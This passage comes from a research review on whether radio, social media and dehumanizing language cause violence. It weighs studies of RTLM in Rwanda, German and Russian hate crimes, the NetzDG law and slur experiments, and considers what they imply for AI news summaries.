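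In FIRE's summary of the research, Danning goes too far in inferring that radio reception is unlikely to cause violence. Prosecutions varied between villages with a standard deviation of 329, so leaving out a real effect of about 48 would barely make the predictions less accurate. The test is better evidence against the claim that RTLM was the main reason some villages were more violent than others, but Yanagizawa-Drott does not make that claim.

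### Later estimates

Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, compared 142 communes and, as Danning reports, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. This is weak evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's result, because his method relies on differences in coverage between villages in the same commune. Comparing whole communes removes those differences and leaves the ones that depend on where RTLM's founders put their transmitters.

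Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton posed a more serious challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), which used new data on coverage and more accurate measures of participation. They found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. Their explanation is that broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people willing to start the killing in a particular place.

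The lack of a significant association does not prove that RTLM had no effect on participation, and Yanagizawa-Drott's own range goes down to about 2%. But the association was no longer significant with better versions of both measures that his total depends on, so it would be unwise to rest an argument on 10% as a precise figure.

Their result also changes the evidence on timing. Straus doubted that RTLM determined where violence started, but he had to guess the station's range. With better coverage data, its influence is easiest to see at the start of the violence. Areas where violence began later could still have reached the same level. Straus describes places where moderates prevented violence until hardliners gained control, after which large numbers of ordinary men joined in.

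### How far 10% agrees with "marginal but real"

If 10% of participants joined because of RTLM, then 90% would have joined anyway, which is close to Straus's conclusion that radio was not the main reason most people took part. In his interviews, 15% said that radio had led them to take part, which is higher than the 6.7% that Yanagizawa-Drott's direct effects add up to. These figures measure different things, but 10% is not surprisingly large given the interviews. Spillovers also fit Straus's account, since he describes groups of hardliners going from place to place to recruit.

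The two are hardest to reconcile on the militias. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 29% of militia violence to RTLM, which is difficult to call marginal. Militias and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing, so the station's share of deaths could be greater than its share of participants. Even if 10% is right, that is about 51,000 additional attackers, so the harm the station did was not marginal, though its place among the causes of the genocide may have been.

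The village comparisons also miss some of the effects that interest Straus most. He thinks RTLM helped hardliners defeat moderates by signaling who held power. If this changed the government's behavior everywhere, it would have raised violence in villages with and without reception, so comparing them would not detect it. But the total could be too high, because if RTLM had stopped broadcasting, the government might have moved its calls for violence to Radio Rwanda or sent more officials to deliver them in person.

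The whole of Rwanda was at war, so comparisons within the country cannot show what RTLM would have done in peacetime. The estimate therefore does not affect Straus's point about context.

### What an AI system has in common with RTLM

State backing gave RTLM much of its influence. Its threats against Hutus who refused to take part in the killings were credible because militias and soldiers were killing Hutus who opposed the new government. An AI assistant run by a private company can't make such threats credibly. It would come much closer to being able to if a government controlled it or dictated its answers about a conflict.

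RTLM also had little competition. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, because few people in the countryside could read the newspapers. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the station's effect on violence was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher. He suggests that people with schooling could read less extreme accounts. Most AI assistant users can check another source in seconds, although they often don't. People whose language has few news outlets, or whose government has closed them, have fewer ways to notice a slanted answer.

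RTLM also reached its listeners all at the same time, which may have helped the militias to coordinate, whereas people use an assistant individually. Militia violence hardly changed as coverage rose from low levels, then increased sharply once most of a village could hear the station, though these estimates are rough.

Other parts of the Rwandan evidence apply more directly. A small audience can matter if it includes the people who organize attacks, and an answer can be dangerous without containing abuse. Suppose the Marens and Odals are at war, and Odal fighters have killed six Marens at a checkpoint. A Maren asks an assistant whether the Odals on his street are a threat. If the assistant replies only with an accurate account of the checkpoint killings, it links civilians to fighters, much as RTLM did.

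Such an answer may be most dangerous at the start of a crisis. RTLM had news on the morning after the assassination, when its main competitor had none, and violence was more likely to begin at once in areas that received its broadcasts. People also turn to AI assistants when they urgently want to know what is happening, and reporters may not yet have confirmed who attacked whom.

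## Social media and attacks on minorities

RTLM had government backing and broadcast during a war, mostly to people with no other source of news. Social media posts come from millions of users, and most of their readers live in peacetime, but economists have still found evidence that social media can increase hate crimes, which target people because of the group they belong to. Most of these crimes do far less harm than the killings in Rwanda, and many are property damage, but they are actions rather than survey answers. Social media platforms are also a closer comparison for AI news intermediaries than a wartime radio station is, because they are private companies that rank posts with software.

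### Anti-refugee posts and internet outages in Germany

About a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and early 2017, two nonprofit groups recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents. Two-thirds were damage to refugee housing, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks. Fortune (2018) mentions a trainee firefighter in Altena who became radicalized online and tried to burn down refugee housing, though a single case can't show whether he would have done it anyway.

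In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) looked for an effect of Facebook on attacks across the whole country. Angry posts about refugees were more common in some weeks than in others, and some towns used Facebook more than others. Suppose that a group of 100 heavy-use towns and a group of 100 light-use towns each have a total of one attack in a quiet week. In a week full of angry posts, the light-use group has two attacks and the heavy-use group has four. Whatever news prompted the posts could explain a rise in both groups, but the two extra attacks in the heavy-use group may be due to Facebook. Müller and Schwarz found this pattern when they compared otherwise similar municipalities.

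In an earlier draft with the same title, Müller and Schwarz (2019) counted the posts about refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. The count ranged from 2 to 259. To measure use of the page, they worked out where its users lived, and found about three per 10,000 inhabitants in the average municipality. They also located users of the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread, to measure Facebook use unrelated to politics. The data covered 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks.

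Euronews (2018) reported that critics doubted whether data from Nutella's Facebook fan page alone could support a claim about violence. Schwarz replied that nobody had figures on Facebook use by municipality, and that activity on the Nutella page was a valid substitute because it was high and unrelated to far-right activity. In the 2019 draft, the Nutella and AfD measures led to the same conclusion.

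A more serious problem is that people in towns with many AfD users might react more strongly to any bad news about refugees, including news on television. To test this, Müller and Schwarz examined weeks when a fault took Facebook down across Germany or cut off the internet in a particular town. If television were responsible, attacks in heavy-use towns should still have risen with the number of angry posts during those weeks, but according to the 2019 draft they did not.

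The outages are the best evidence that Facebook itself mattered, but they provide few events to study. The draft's figures imply about nine weeks with a major Facebook outage, so anything else unusual about those weeks could affect the result. There were hundreds of local internet outages, but the average municipality had an attack only about once every 150 weeks. At that rate, 300 week-long outages would coincide with about two attacks. An internet outage also cuts off news sites and messaging apps, though Müller and Schwarz found no sign that general internet use explained the result once they accounted for social media.

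*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports a 10% higher chance of an attack in a given week for each standard deviation of AfD Facebook users per person. In an average municipality, that would mean an attack about every 135 weeks instead of every 150. Press coverage in 2018 made the effect look much larger. The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated the claim that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The two figures use different measures of Facebook use, so they are not directly comparable, but only the 10% figure comes from the published study.

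The subject of the posts seems to have mattered. In the 2019 draft, posts on the AfD's page about topics other than refugees, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees. The published study also found that right-wing posts covered a narrower range of subjects and used more loaded language than news reports. This difference could have contributed to the attacks, but the outages can't be used to test that, because they cut people off from both mild and loaded posts.

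### Twitter and anti-Muslim crime in the United States

Some of Twitter's first users joined around the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, which gave their home counties a head start on the platform. Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, used this head start as a different kind of natural experiment, to separate the effect of Twitter from other differences between American counties. They found that counties with higher Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries.

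People who attend a technology and music festival are probably not typical of the country. Their home counties may be younger or richer, for example. Such differences are a problem only if they would have changed the trend in anti-Muslim crime after 2016 even without Twitter. That is hard to rule out, because Donald Trump's campaign changed so much else in American politics at the same time.

Müller and Schwarz also found that in the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims, his followers posted more xenophobic tweets, cable news channels mentioned Muslims more often, and hate crimes increased. An outside event could have prompted both Trump's tweets and the crimes. If his tweets did contribute, they may have done so partly through television coverage, which reached people who never used Twitter. An AI assistant that summarizes the day's news could similarly carry an inflammatory post to a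 new audience, even if it quotes the post only to report that someone wrote it.

### Russian cities with and without strong nationalism

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova, 2019) studies ethnic hate crimes in Russia using partly accidental differences in how widely social media had spread in each city. VK, Russia's largest network, first became popular among students who had attended university at the same time as its founder, so their home cities gained users early.

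Wider use of social media led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. This matches Straus's argument that radio's influence in Rwanda depended on the conditions around it.

However, strongly nationalist Russian cities may also have more organized gangs or more lenient police, and either could be what turns online hostility into attacks, rather than nationalism itself. Hate crimes are also likely to be rarer in less nationalist cities, which would make a small effect there hard to detect. The finding therefore shows where the danger was greatest, but is weaker evidence that social media is harmless elsewhere.

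The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators. The researchers think one reason is that social media makes it easier to find people who feel the same way.

A national survey experiment found that social media had also made young people and those with less education more xenophobic, but no more willing to express these views openly. This is roughly the reverse of the Pittsburgh result, where news of Trump's local victory changed public donations but not private ones. Social media may persuade people without making them think their neighbors would approve.

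Müller and Schwarz similarly argue that Facebook spread hostility that had other sources, rather than creating attacks from nothing. If prior hostility matters this much, a developer who tests an AI summary on ordinary readers could miss its effect on the few who already hate the group it describes. This concern is not just theoretical, because the Reuters Institute found that chatbot news use is above average on both the far left and the far right, though most people with extreme views are not violent.

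### Attacks after Germany's content-removal law

If hateful posts increase attacks, removing them should reduce attacks. Germany tried this with the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017. It let the government fine large social media companies up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content promptly after a complaint. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since taken over the law's role, as HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024) explains.

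Jiménez Durán and colleagues first checked whether the law changed what people posted. They used software that scores how offensive a tweet is from 0 to 1. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8. After the law, tweets about refugees became about 5% less offensive among AfD followers and 19% less offensive among the users whose earlier tweets had been worst. The researchers could see only tweets that had not been deleted, so they can't tell how much of the change came from deletions and how much from users restraining themselves.

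They then compared attacks on refugees from 2016 to 2019 in municipalities with many and few AfD Facebook followers, because the law should have had more effect where more people had been seeing hateful posts. Attacks fell by 1% more for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers per person.

That figure may understate the change. The researchers analyzed the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. The law reduced this measure by 0.009, which they read as a 1% fall. That is reasonable when counts are large, but most municipalities had no attacks in most quarters. The reduction is about 7.5% of the measure's average before the law, which was 0.12. A fall of that size is harder to explain by a 5% drop in toxicity, unless companies mainly removed the posts most likely to lead to violence.

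The comparison assumes that, without the law, attacks would have followed similar trends in municipalities with many and few AfD followers. Before the law, the gap in attacks between the two groups stayed steady, even as the national total fell a long way from its peak in early 2016. This makes it unlikely that attacks later fell more in places with many followers only because of a delayed return to normal from a higher level.

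The timing of the 2017 election is a more serious problem. The AfD entered parliament just before the law took effect, and its supporters may have behaved differently once they had representatives there. Jiménez Durán and colleagues reply that, once they adjusted for other parties' results, attacks fell less, not more, in areas with a higher AfD vote. In an earlier draft, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) found the opposite until they adjusted for more local characteristics, so this reply depends on which adjustments they make. The estimate for Facebook followers hardly changed in either version, which is better evidence that the election does not explain it.

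They also estimated the law's effect on all violent hate crimes in Germany, including those not aimed at refugees. They compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of 21 other countries whose combined hate crime rate had closely followed Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic Germany. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each of the other countries had passed the law instead, Germany ranked first out of 22, which had a 4.5% probability of happening by chance. Homicides, which the law should not have affected, showed no similar change. Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany, which seems a strange match, but removing it did not change the conclusion.

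### How removing posts could prevent attacks

The law does not seem to have improved people's views of refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a German survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018. Views did not improve among people who used social media at least once a week compared with people who used it less or not at all, and the same was true among AfD supporters. The survey would probably have missed a change among the few people likely to attack someone, but it does not support the idea that removing hateful posts made the public more tolerant.

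The researchers think it became harder to organize attacks. The fall was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one. But they knew the number of perpetrators for only about 900 incidents, or 9%. Among these, incidents with several perpetrators also seem to have been more common, so a fall twice as large in absolute terms could be the same in percentage terms. The Russian result is stronger evidence for coordination, and it makes this explanation of the German result more plausible.

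People who only read posts may have mattered too. The law had a larger effect in municipalities where AfD followers posted more often, but a larger number of followers still predicted a fall in attacks after accounting for how much they posted. This is hard to explain solely by a few people who write posts and organize attacks.

*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. Deletion also removes discussion of topics that people tend to talk about in offensive language, and rewriting can preserve more of it. But if hateful posts are dangerous because they help attackers find each other, changing the tone may not be enough. Suppose a Maren writes, "Odal scum. Everyone to the market at nine." A model could turn this into "I'm angry with the Odals. Let's meet at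 the market at nine," which is polite but just as useful for gathering a crowd.

Removing content can also restrict freedom of expression. Germany fell from third in 2016 to 17th in 2020 in an expert index of freedom of expression, though Jiménez Durán and colleagues can't say whether the law was responsible. They found no increase in online complaints about censorship, and use of the regulated platforms rose by about 8% compared with similar trends elsewhere. They warn against treating their results as support for content moderation in general.

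### People who left Facebook in Bosnia

Asimovic, Nagler, Bonneau and Tucker (2021) found a very different result in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*. They ran a randomized experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. Some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for a week around the July 2019 anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniak men and boys. People who left the site had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected a break from Facebook to improve feelings toward those groups.

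This may be because of what people do when they leave Facebook. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed a participant's area was. Someone who lives among their own group may have little contact with other groups except online. Without Facebook, they lose that contact and spend the anniversary talking with neighbors who share their view of the war. In a mixed town, the same person might spend the extra time with people from other groups.

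Random assignment makes this experiment's result more reliable than those of the hate crime studies, but the result covers only attitudes over one week. It is compatible with the Russian finding, because most users of a platform could become slightly friendlier toward other groups while a few use it to plan attacks. The experiment also shows that taking people off social media may not reduce hostility if the conversations that replace it are worse. Likewise, a reader who stops using an AI assistant for news about a conflict may turn to a more partisan source.

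### What the record from Myanmar can establish

The evidence on Myanmar comes mainly from documents and testimony. Amnesty International describes how decades of military rule had denied people varied news sources before Facebook suddenly became dominant. About 1% of the population was online in 2011, compared with at least 40% in 2017. A program called Free Basics let many people use a limited version of Facebook without using up their mobile data. Domestic journalists could not safely criticize the government, so there was often little reliable reporting to counter a rumor on Facebook.

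Hateful posts and false stories about the Rohingya spread on Facebook, and Fortune wrote that the company often seemed slow to act when governments in Myanmar and Sri Lanka asked it to restrain users who spread such ideas. This record matters for judging the company's conduct, including in lawsuits, but we can't tell from it how many fewer people would have died without Facebook. The site spread across Myanmar during a wider political transition, and nothing like the hills that blocked radio reception in parts of Rwanda separated otherwise similar places with and without it. Soldiers also carried out much of the violence, and their commanders might have ordered it regardless of what civilians read.

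Researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, found that Facebook users in Myanmar were less intolerant than people who were offline. They conclude that intolerance has many causes and that efforts to reduce it should go beyond social media. But people who get online early often differ from those who don't, for example in education, so the comparison does not show that Facebook made anyone more tolerant. It also provides little evidence about violence, because it measured attitudes.

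### Access, content, coordination and ranking

Petrova and Tapsoba call for more synthesis between areas of research on information and conflict. This would be useful for the hate crime studies, partly because few independent teams produced them. Müller and Schwarz worked on all the German and American ones, and Petrova co-authored the Russian one. The findings on persuasion also differ. Social media made some Russians more xenophobic, while Germany's law apparently reduced attacks without changing attitudes. These results may be compatible, because years of reading hostile posts could change opinions in ways that a year of milder posts does not reverse. None of the studies isolates the effect of incentives.

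Most of the studies examine access to a platform. People in Germany lost access during outages, and some American counties and Russian cities gained it sooner than others because of early users. Access includes everything a platform offers, from the posts to the other users, so a company cannot tell from a harmful effect of access which feature to change. The German law provides better evidence about content, because some posts disappeared while people kept their accounts. But a deleted post can both persuade readers and help attackers find each other, and this evidence does not separate the two effects.

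Evidence from two countries supports the idea that social media helps people coordinate attacks on minorities. An AI assistant is less useful for this than a feed because it answers each user privately. When it summarizes posts, it may also leave out signals such as the number of likes, while still passing on the posts' claims. But it could still help a crowd form, for example by telling a user where an anti-Odal protest is gathering and how many people are expected.

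None of these studies tests ranking, though it is central to Amnesty International's case against Meta. The German law punished companies for leaving hateful posts online, but did not require them to change how they ranked the rest. The nearest evidence is in Müller and Schwarz's 2019 draft, which found a weaker link between anti-refugee posts and attacks during weeks when the European soccer championship, the Brexit vote or Trump's election took up much of the news. If other stories can draw people's attention away from hostile ones, a feed that moves hostile posts down might have a similar effect. Experiments that re-rank feeds can test this directly, but so far they have measured users' feelings rather than attacks.

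## Language that compares people to animals or disease

Experiments can show whether the wording of a post matters, unlike the outages in Germany, because researchers can give people texts that differ in only a few words. Several experiments test language that compares people to animals or disease, as RTLM's presenters did when they called Tutsis cockroaches.

Psychologists call such language dehumanizing, but they also use the word for the belief that a group is less than fully human. Either can occur without the other. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) study the belief in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. They define blatant dehumanization as an explicit denial of a group's humanity that an ordinary observer would recognize as such. Subtler forms include assuming that members of another group feel less pride or regret than members of one's own.

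The most common measure uses the "Ascent of Man", the popular picture of evolution in which five silhouettes progress from a four-legged ancestor to an upright human. People rate a group on a slider that corresponds to the picture, from 0 (not at all human) to 100 (fully human). The rating doesn't show why they chose it. A Maren who hates the Odals might rate them 20 as an insult while knowing that they are human.

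### Removing restraint or expressing dislike

In the 1970s, the psychologists Herbert Kelman and Albert Bandura argued that moral inhibitions normally stop people from harming others, and that seeing victims as less than human weakens these inhibitions. Officials who work to prevent genocide often rely on this theory.

Critics of the view that dehumanization leads to violence include the psychologists Paul Bloom, Harriet Over and Tage Rai and the philosopher Kate Manne. As Landry and colleagues summarize the criticism, people often commit violence because they think it is right. They believe their victims deserve to suffer and want them to understand why, which makes sense only if they see the victims as human. Attackers may also call people vermin to humiliate them, which again assumes that the victims are human.

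Propagandists also call their victims criminals and traitors, words that describe people. Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, add that a Nazi propaganda book compared good people to good mushrooms as well as bad people to poisonous ones. In the critics' view, "rats" may only be a forceful way to express and spread dislike. If so, an assistant that replaced "rats" with "criminals" might leave its readers just as hostile.

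Defenders of the theory reply that dehumanization can be partial. Committed Nazis knew that Jews belonged to the human species but believed they lacked moral qualities essential to being truly human. Such a belief can also give people a moral reason to kill, by making a group seem dangerous and incapable of change. And dehumanization doesn't always involve dislike. Some European colonizers may have felt warmly toward indigenous people while believing they had no rational soul.

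### People who see a group as less than human

Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing people who dislike a group equally but differ in how human they think it is. Landry and colleagues began by combining 120 existing studies of 128,022 people in a meta-analysis. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Dehumanization and dislike correlated with each other at 0.40.

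When the researchers put dehumanization and dislike into one model, dehumanization still predicted support for violence nearly as strongly, but dislike lost most of its predictive power. Among people with the same level of dislike, those who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on dehumanization scored 0.30 SD higher on support for violence. The equivalent figure for dislike was 0.04 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

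However, 63% of the results used a weak measure of dislike, such as a feeling thermometer. Such general coldness correlated only 0.09 with support for violence, compared with 0.25 for intense emotions such as anger and 0.33 for prejudiced attitudes. If all the studies had measured prejudice, and it overlapped with dehumanization to the same degree, the standard formula would give dislike almost as strong a link to support for violence as dehumanization (about 0.23 versus 0.26).

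Landry and colleagues then ran new surveys of 3,773 people with better measures of dislike. They asked how much contempt, anger, disgust and hatred people felt toward a group and how immoral and unintelligent they thought it was. In some samples they also adjusted for aggressive personality and political attitudes. The adjusted figures below give the increase in support for violence, in SDs, associated with each one-SD increase in dehumanization.

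| Who answered | Whom they rated | Violence in question | Correlation with dehumanization | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists, pedophiles | Killing the group | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Russians | Ukrainians | War crimes | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Ukrainians | Russians | War crimes | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | Genocidal violence | 0.61 | 0.31 |
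| Palestinians | Israelis | Genocidal violence | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Indian Hindus | Muslims | Killing extremists | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Indian Muslims | Hindus | Killing extremists | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Dislike and the other factors explained much of the original relationship in most samples, but dehumanization remained a significant predictor in all seven. The Palestinian result is less certain than the others because 83% of the people who started that survey did not finish it.

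Outside the Palestinian sample, the researchers also asked 1,180 people who had rated a group at 70 or below whether they meant the rating literally. Fifty-nine percent said they did, and the rest said they were expressing some other attitude. Those who meant it literally scored 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for violence than equally hostile people who meant it metaphorically.

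These surveys recorded what people said they supported, and they can't show which attitude came first. A Ukrainian might have wanted revenge on Russians first and only later come to see them as less than human.

Landry and colleagues tested cause and effect in an experiment with 753 Americans. They tried to reduce dehumanization, to avoid making anyone more hostile. One group read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance in Ukraine and regretted the invasion, then watched videos of soldiers expressing guilt. The other group saw nothing. The article and videos reduced dehumanization of Russian soldiers by about half a standard deviation (SD). They also reduced support for Ukrainian war crimes against Russian soldiers, such as executing prisoners, by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.40 SD.

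Every measure of dislike fell too. In a statistical model of how the material worked, the path through dehumanization was the strongest. But the researchers changed all these attitudes at once and measured them in one sitting, so a belief they did not measure could have caused the result. For example, participants may have concluded that many of the soldiers had no choice about fighting. Also, one group had 341 people and the other had 412. Assignment by coin toss would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so some people may have dropped out when they saw the material. The experiment, which did not test slurs, is good evidence that news about soldiers' remorse can lower support for killing them, and weaker evidence about why.

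### Adding animal names to similar sentences

Enock and Over tested slurs in two studies. In each, 208 British adults read about two invented political parties in a Southern European country. Both parties were criticized in a series of ten short quotes from voters. For one party, seven of the quotes also contained an animal name. For example, a remark that the country would be better off without the party in power ended with "They are snakes." The other animals were apes, cockroaches, dogs, pigs, rats and vermin. The researchers varied which party received the slurs and which set of sentences contained them.

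Participants then rated how far they would support harming each party. In the first study, the average was 58.2 out of 100 for the party described with slurs and 47.3 for the other, a difference of about half a standard deviation. In the second, the averages were 50.6 and 42.0, a difference of about two-fifths of a standard deviation. Because the parties were fictional, participants had no existing hatred of them, so such words can do more than express a hostility that writer and reader already share.

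The slurs worsened participants' opinions of the parties' character but did not make the parties seem less human. In the first study, participants rated each party on traits that people regard as uniquely human, both good ("cultured") and bad ("corrupt"), and on traits that humans share with animals. The slurs lowered ratings on the good traits and raised them on the bad ones, whether or not the traits were uniquely human. The second study found the same pattern for emotions, including humility and resentment. Participants whose opinion of a party's character fell most were also the most willing to harm that party, while changes in perceived humanness barely predicted willingness to harm.

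The harms were all hypothetical and non-physical. Participants said how likely they were to join a protest or sign a petition to dissolve the party, and how severely they would restrict its funding and use of social media. Some of these are ordinary political acts. Each participant saw one party with slurs and one without, so some may have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly.

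Another limitation is that the studies compared slurs such as "They are snakes" with no insult at all, so "They are crooks" might have had the same effect. Enock and Over call for research that compares animal names with other hostile labels.

### Where the two sets of results conflict

The two papers mostly address different questions. Landry and colleagues studied people who already saw a group as less than human, while Enock and Over studied how reading animal names affects people. Reading "rats" may convince almost no one that the Odals are subhuman, even if the few Marens who do believe it are the most willing to see Odals killed. The researchers also measured dehumanization differently. Enock and Over did not use the Ascent of Man scale, and they accept that slurs might cause a kind of dehumanization they did not measure.

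Researchers disagree about why people become willing to harm a group. Enock and Over attribute it to a belief that the group has a bad character. Landry and colleagues asked people how immoral and unintelligent the group was, and dehumanization still predicted support for violence after they adjusted for the answers. This is evidence that a low rating on the dehumanization scale is more than another way of calling people bad.

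The link between the Ascent of Man scale and support for violence doesn't prove that people literally see a group as less than human. Every survey question measures dislike imperfectly, so the scale may predict support for violence because it picks up some dislike that the other questions miss. Asking people whether they meant their answers literally doesn't fully solve this, because the literal option was that they believed the group was less than human "in some sense", which could also express moral condemnation. People who chose that option were more likely to describe the group as inherently depraved, and critics think such condemnation motivates much violence.

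An experiment could help settle the dispute by randomly adding slurs to a text, then measuring dislike, answers on the Ascent of Man scale and support for physical violence. Developers already have reason to take slurs seriously, because in the British studies slurs increased support for harm even though readers did not take them literally.

### Disease metaphors

Experiments on disease metaphors use a better comparison text, because that text is also hostile. In *How Dehumanization Influences Attitudes Towards Immigrants* (Utych, 2018), white Americans read one of two arguments against illegal immigration, both printed in Utych's summary of the experiment. One describes immigration as a "controversial issue" and argues for border security to "control the danger". The other describes it as a "toxic issue" and a "disease", and argues for measures to "quarantine the poison".

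Readers of the disease version were more in favor of reducing immigration and increasing border security, and more opposed to legal status for undocumented immigrants. The differences were a third to a half as large as those between liberals and conservatives, a large effect for a few changed words. Readers also felt angrier and more disgusted, and these emotions accounted for 30–40% of the effect on policy views. The study measured support for policies that can harm people, not support for violence.

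The two texts don't match perfectly. One says amnesty "exacerbates the problem", while the disease text says it "kills the patient", which is a stronger claim as well as a medical one. The disease text also applies most of its metaphors to immigration rather than to immigrants, so a filter that looked only for insults aimed at people would miss nearly all of them.

Valtorta and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors matter*, used a similar text about Vabals, an invented population settling on a distant planet. The planet's president complains about them, calling a Vabal "a typical parasite" in one version and "a typical villain" in the other. In the first study, with 201 Italians, readers of the parasite version rated Vabals as less like humans (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 3.77 for the villain version) and much more like viruses (3.52 against 1.70). A second study, with 204 people, produced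 similar ratings.

Differences between the studies may explain why this appears to contradict the British finding that slurs leave perceived humanness unchanged. Readers know that members of a political party are human, but they could reasonably wonder whether Vabals are. "Villain" also suggests a person, so the comparison text may have made Vabals seem more human. Finally, Italian participants rated how well words such as "person" fitted Vabals, instead of rating the group's traits as British participants did.

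The kind of aggression matters more for news about conflict. In the first study, the disease version increased willingness to harm Vabals indirectly, such as by excluding them from society, from 1.83 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. Willingness to attack them directly, such as by throwing something, was lower with the disease version (1.53, compared with 1.88). Participants given the disease version also chose to sit farther from a Vabal in a picture of a bench. In the second study, seeing Vabals as viruses was associated with more indirect aggression, except among people who were not easily disgusted.

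Disease metaphors may therefore make people want to avoid a group more than hit its members. This is little reassurance in a real conflict, because excluding a group can mean driving families out of their homes, and someone could vote for that without being violent themselves. However, the targets were imaginary and the participants could not act on their answers.

### Nazi propaganda before and during the Holocaust

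Germans lived with Nazi propaganda for years, far longer than the few minutes participants in these experiments spent reading hostile texts. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, examined 140 pieces of this propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. In passages about Jews, they counted words for feelings and sensations, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for thought and intention, such as "plan".

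Landry, Orr and Mere date the start of the Holocaust to July 1941. Before then, words for feelings became rarer in passages about Jews and more common in other passages from the same propaganda. This fits the theory that dehumanization weakens moral restraint, because people care less about those they don't imagine having feelings. After the killing began, words for intention became more frequent in passages about Jews, especially words for planning and evil. That fits the critics' view better, because an enemy must have a mind to plot. They suggest that propagandists came to portray Jews as both cunning and morally subhuman, perhaps to justify the murders or because the war was going badly.

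The data are sparse, with only 58 of the 210 months containing at least 100 words about Jews to analyze. Too little text was available for 81% of months before July 1941 and 44% after it. The changes were also small. Even a clear trend would show only what propagandists wrote, not how it affected readers, and leaders may have changed their propaganda because they were preparing for mass murder.

The study shows that writers can deny people's inner lives without comparing them to animals. A summary could do the same by describing how frightened the Marens were but only what the Odals had planned.

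### Exposure to hateful media

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of hateful content. The review covers abuse of every kind, so it can't isolate the effects of comparisons to animals or disease, but it shows which outcomes researchers have found that exposure affects.

In eight experiments, exposure to language that compares people to animals or disease worsened attitudes toward the targeted group by an average of 0.41 SD. The margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.82, and the results varied so much that another experiment could plausibly find that attitudes improved. Support for political violence rose by only 0.08 SD, which is not statistically significant. Similarly, treatments in the 2024 megastudy changed feelings more often than they changed support for violence.

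But the result for violence comes from just two experiments with 373 people in total. One showed anti-Muslim propaganda to Muslims, so it measured how the targets of propaganda react, not whether propaganda recruits people to attack them. The one remaining experiment is far too little evidence to conclude that hateful content leaves support for violence unchanged.

The evidence on behavior is no stronger. In two surveys, people who saw more hateful content also reported more violent behavior (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations), but violent people may look for such content. Two studies that compared regions found almost no link between online hate and hate crime. The review's search ended in December 2021, before the studies of American Twitter use and Germany's content-removal law came out.

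### Quoting a slur and asserting it

Suppose a Maren politician tells a rally that the Odals are rats who must leave the market. An assistant could quote the word "rats", say that the politician insulted the Odals, or adopt the comparison in its own voice by writing about "the Odal infestation of the market".

In the experiments with closely matched texts, changes of wording like these altered support for social exclusion, immigration policy and restrictions on a party. None of those experiments showed that such wording increases support for physical attacks. Only Valtorta and colleagues asked about attacks, and in their first study the disease metaphors reduced willingness to carry them out.

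Slurs can increase support for harm even when a news story quotes them from someone else. In the British studies, participants read a fictional story in which a politically independent newspaper quoted voters. All the animal names appeared in those quotes, and support for harm still rose by 9 to 11 points out of 100. Valtorta and colleagues attributed their disease metaphors to a president, while Utych had the writer use them directly. Both found effects, but the experiments differ too much in their subjects and measures to show whether readers discount a slur that comes from someone else. None of the studies here compared the same slur as a quotation and as the writer's own claim.

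The quotes in the British studies also appeared without any reply. A news report might follow "rats" with a condemnation or with an answer from the Odals, and either could change how readers respond.

When a politician compares people to animals or disease, the wording is news. A report that said only "The politician criticized the Odals" would hide how hostile the speech was from people with good reason to know, such as an Odal trader deciding whether to open her stall on Monday.

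## Which victims and causes the news shows

A report without slurs can still give readers a one-sided picture of who suffered and who was responsible. Anyone who writes about an attack makes at least four choices that affect this picture. In each pair below, both sentences could be true of the market fight.

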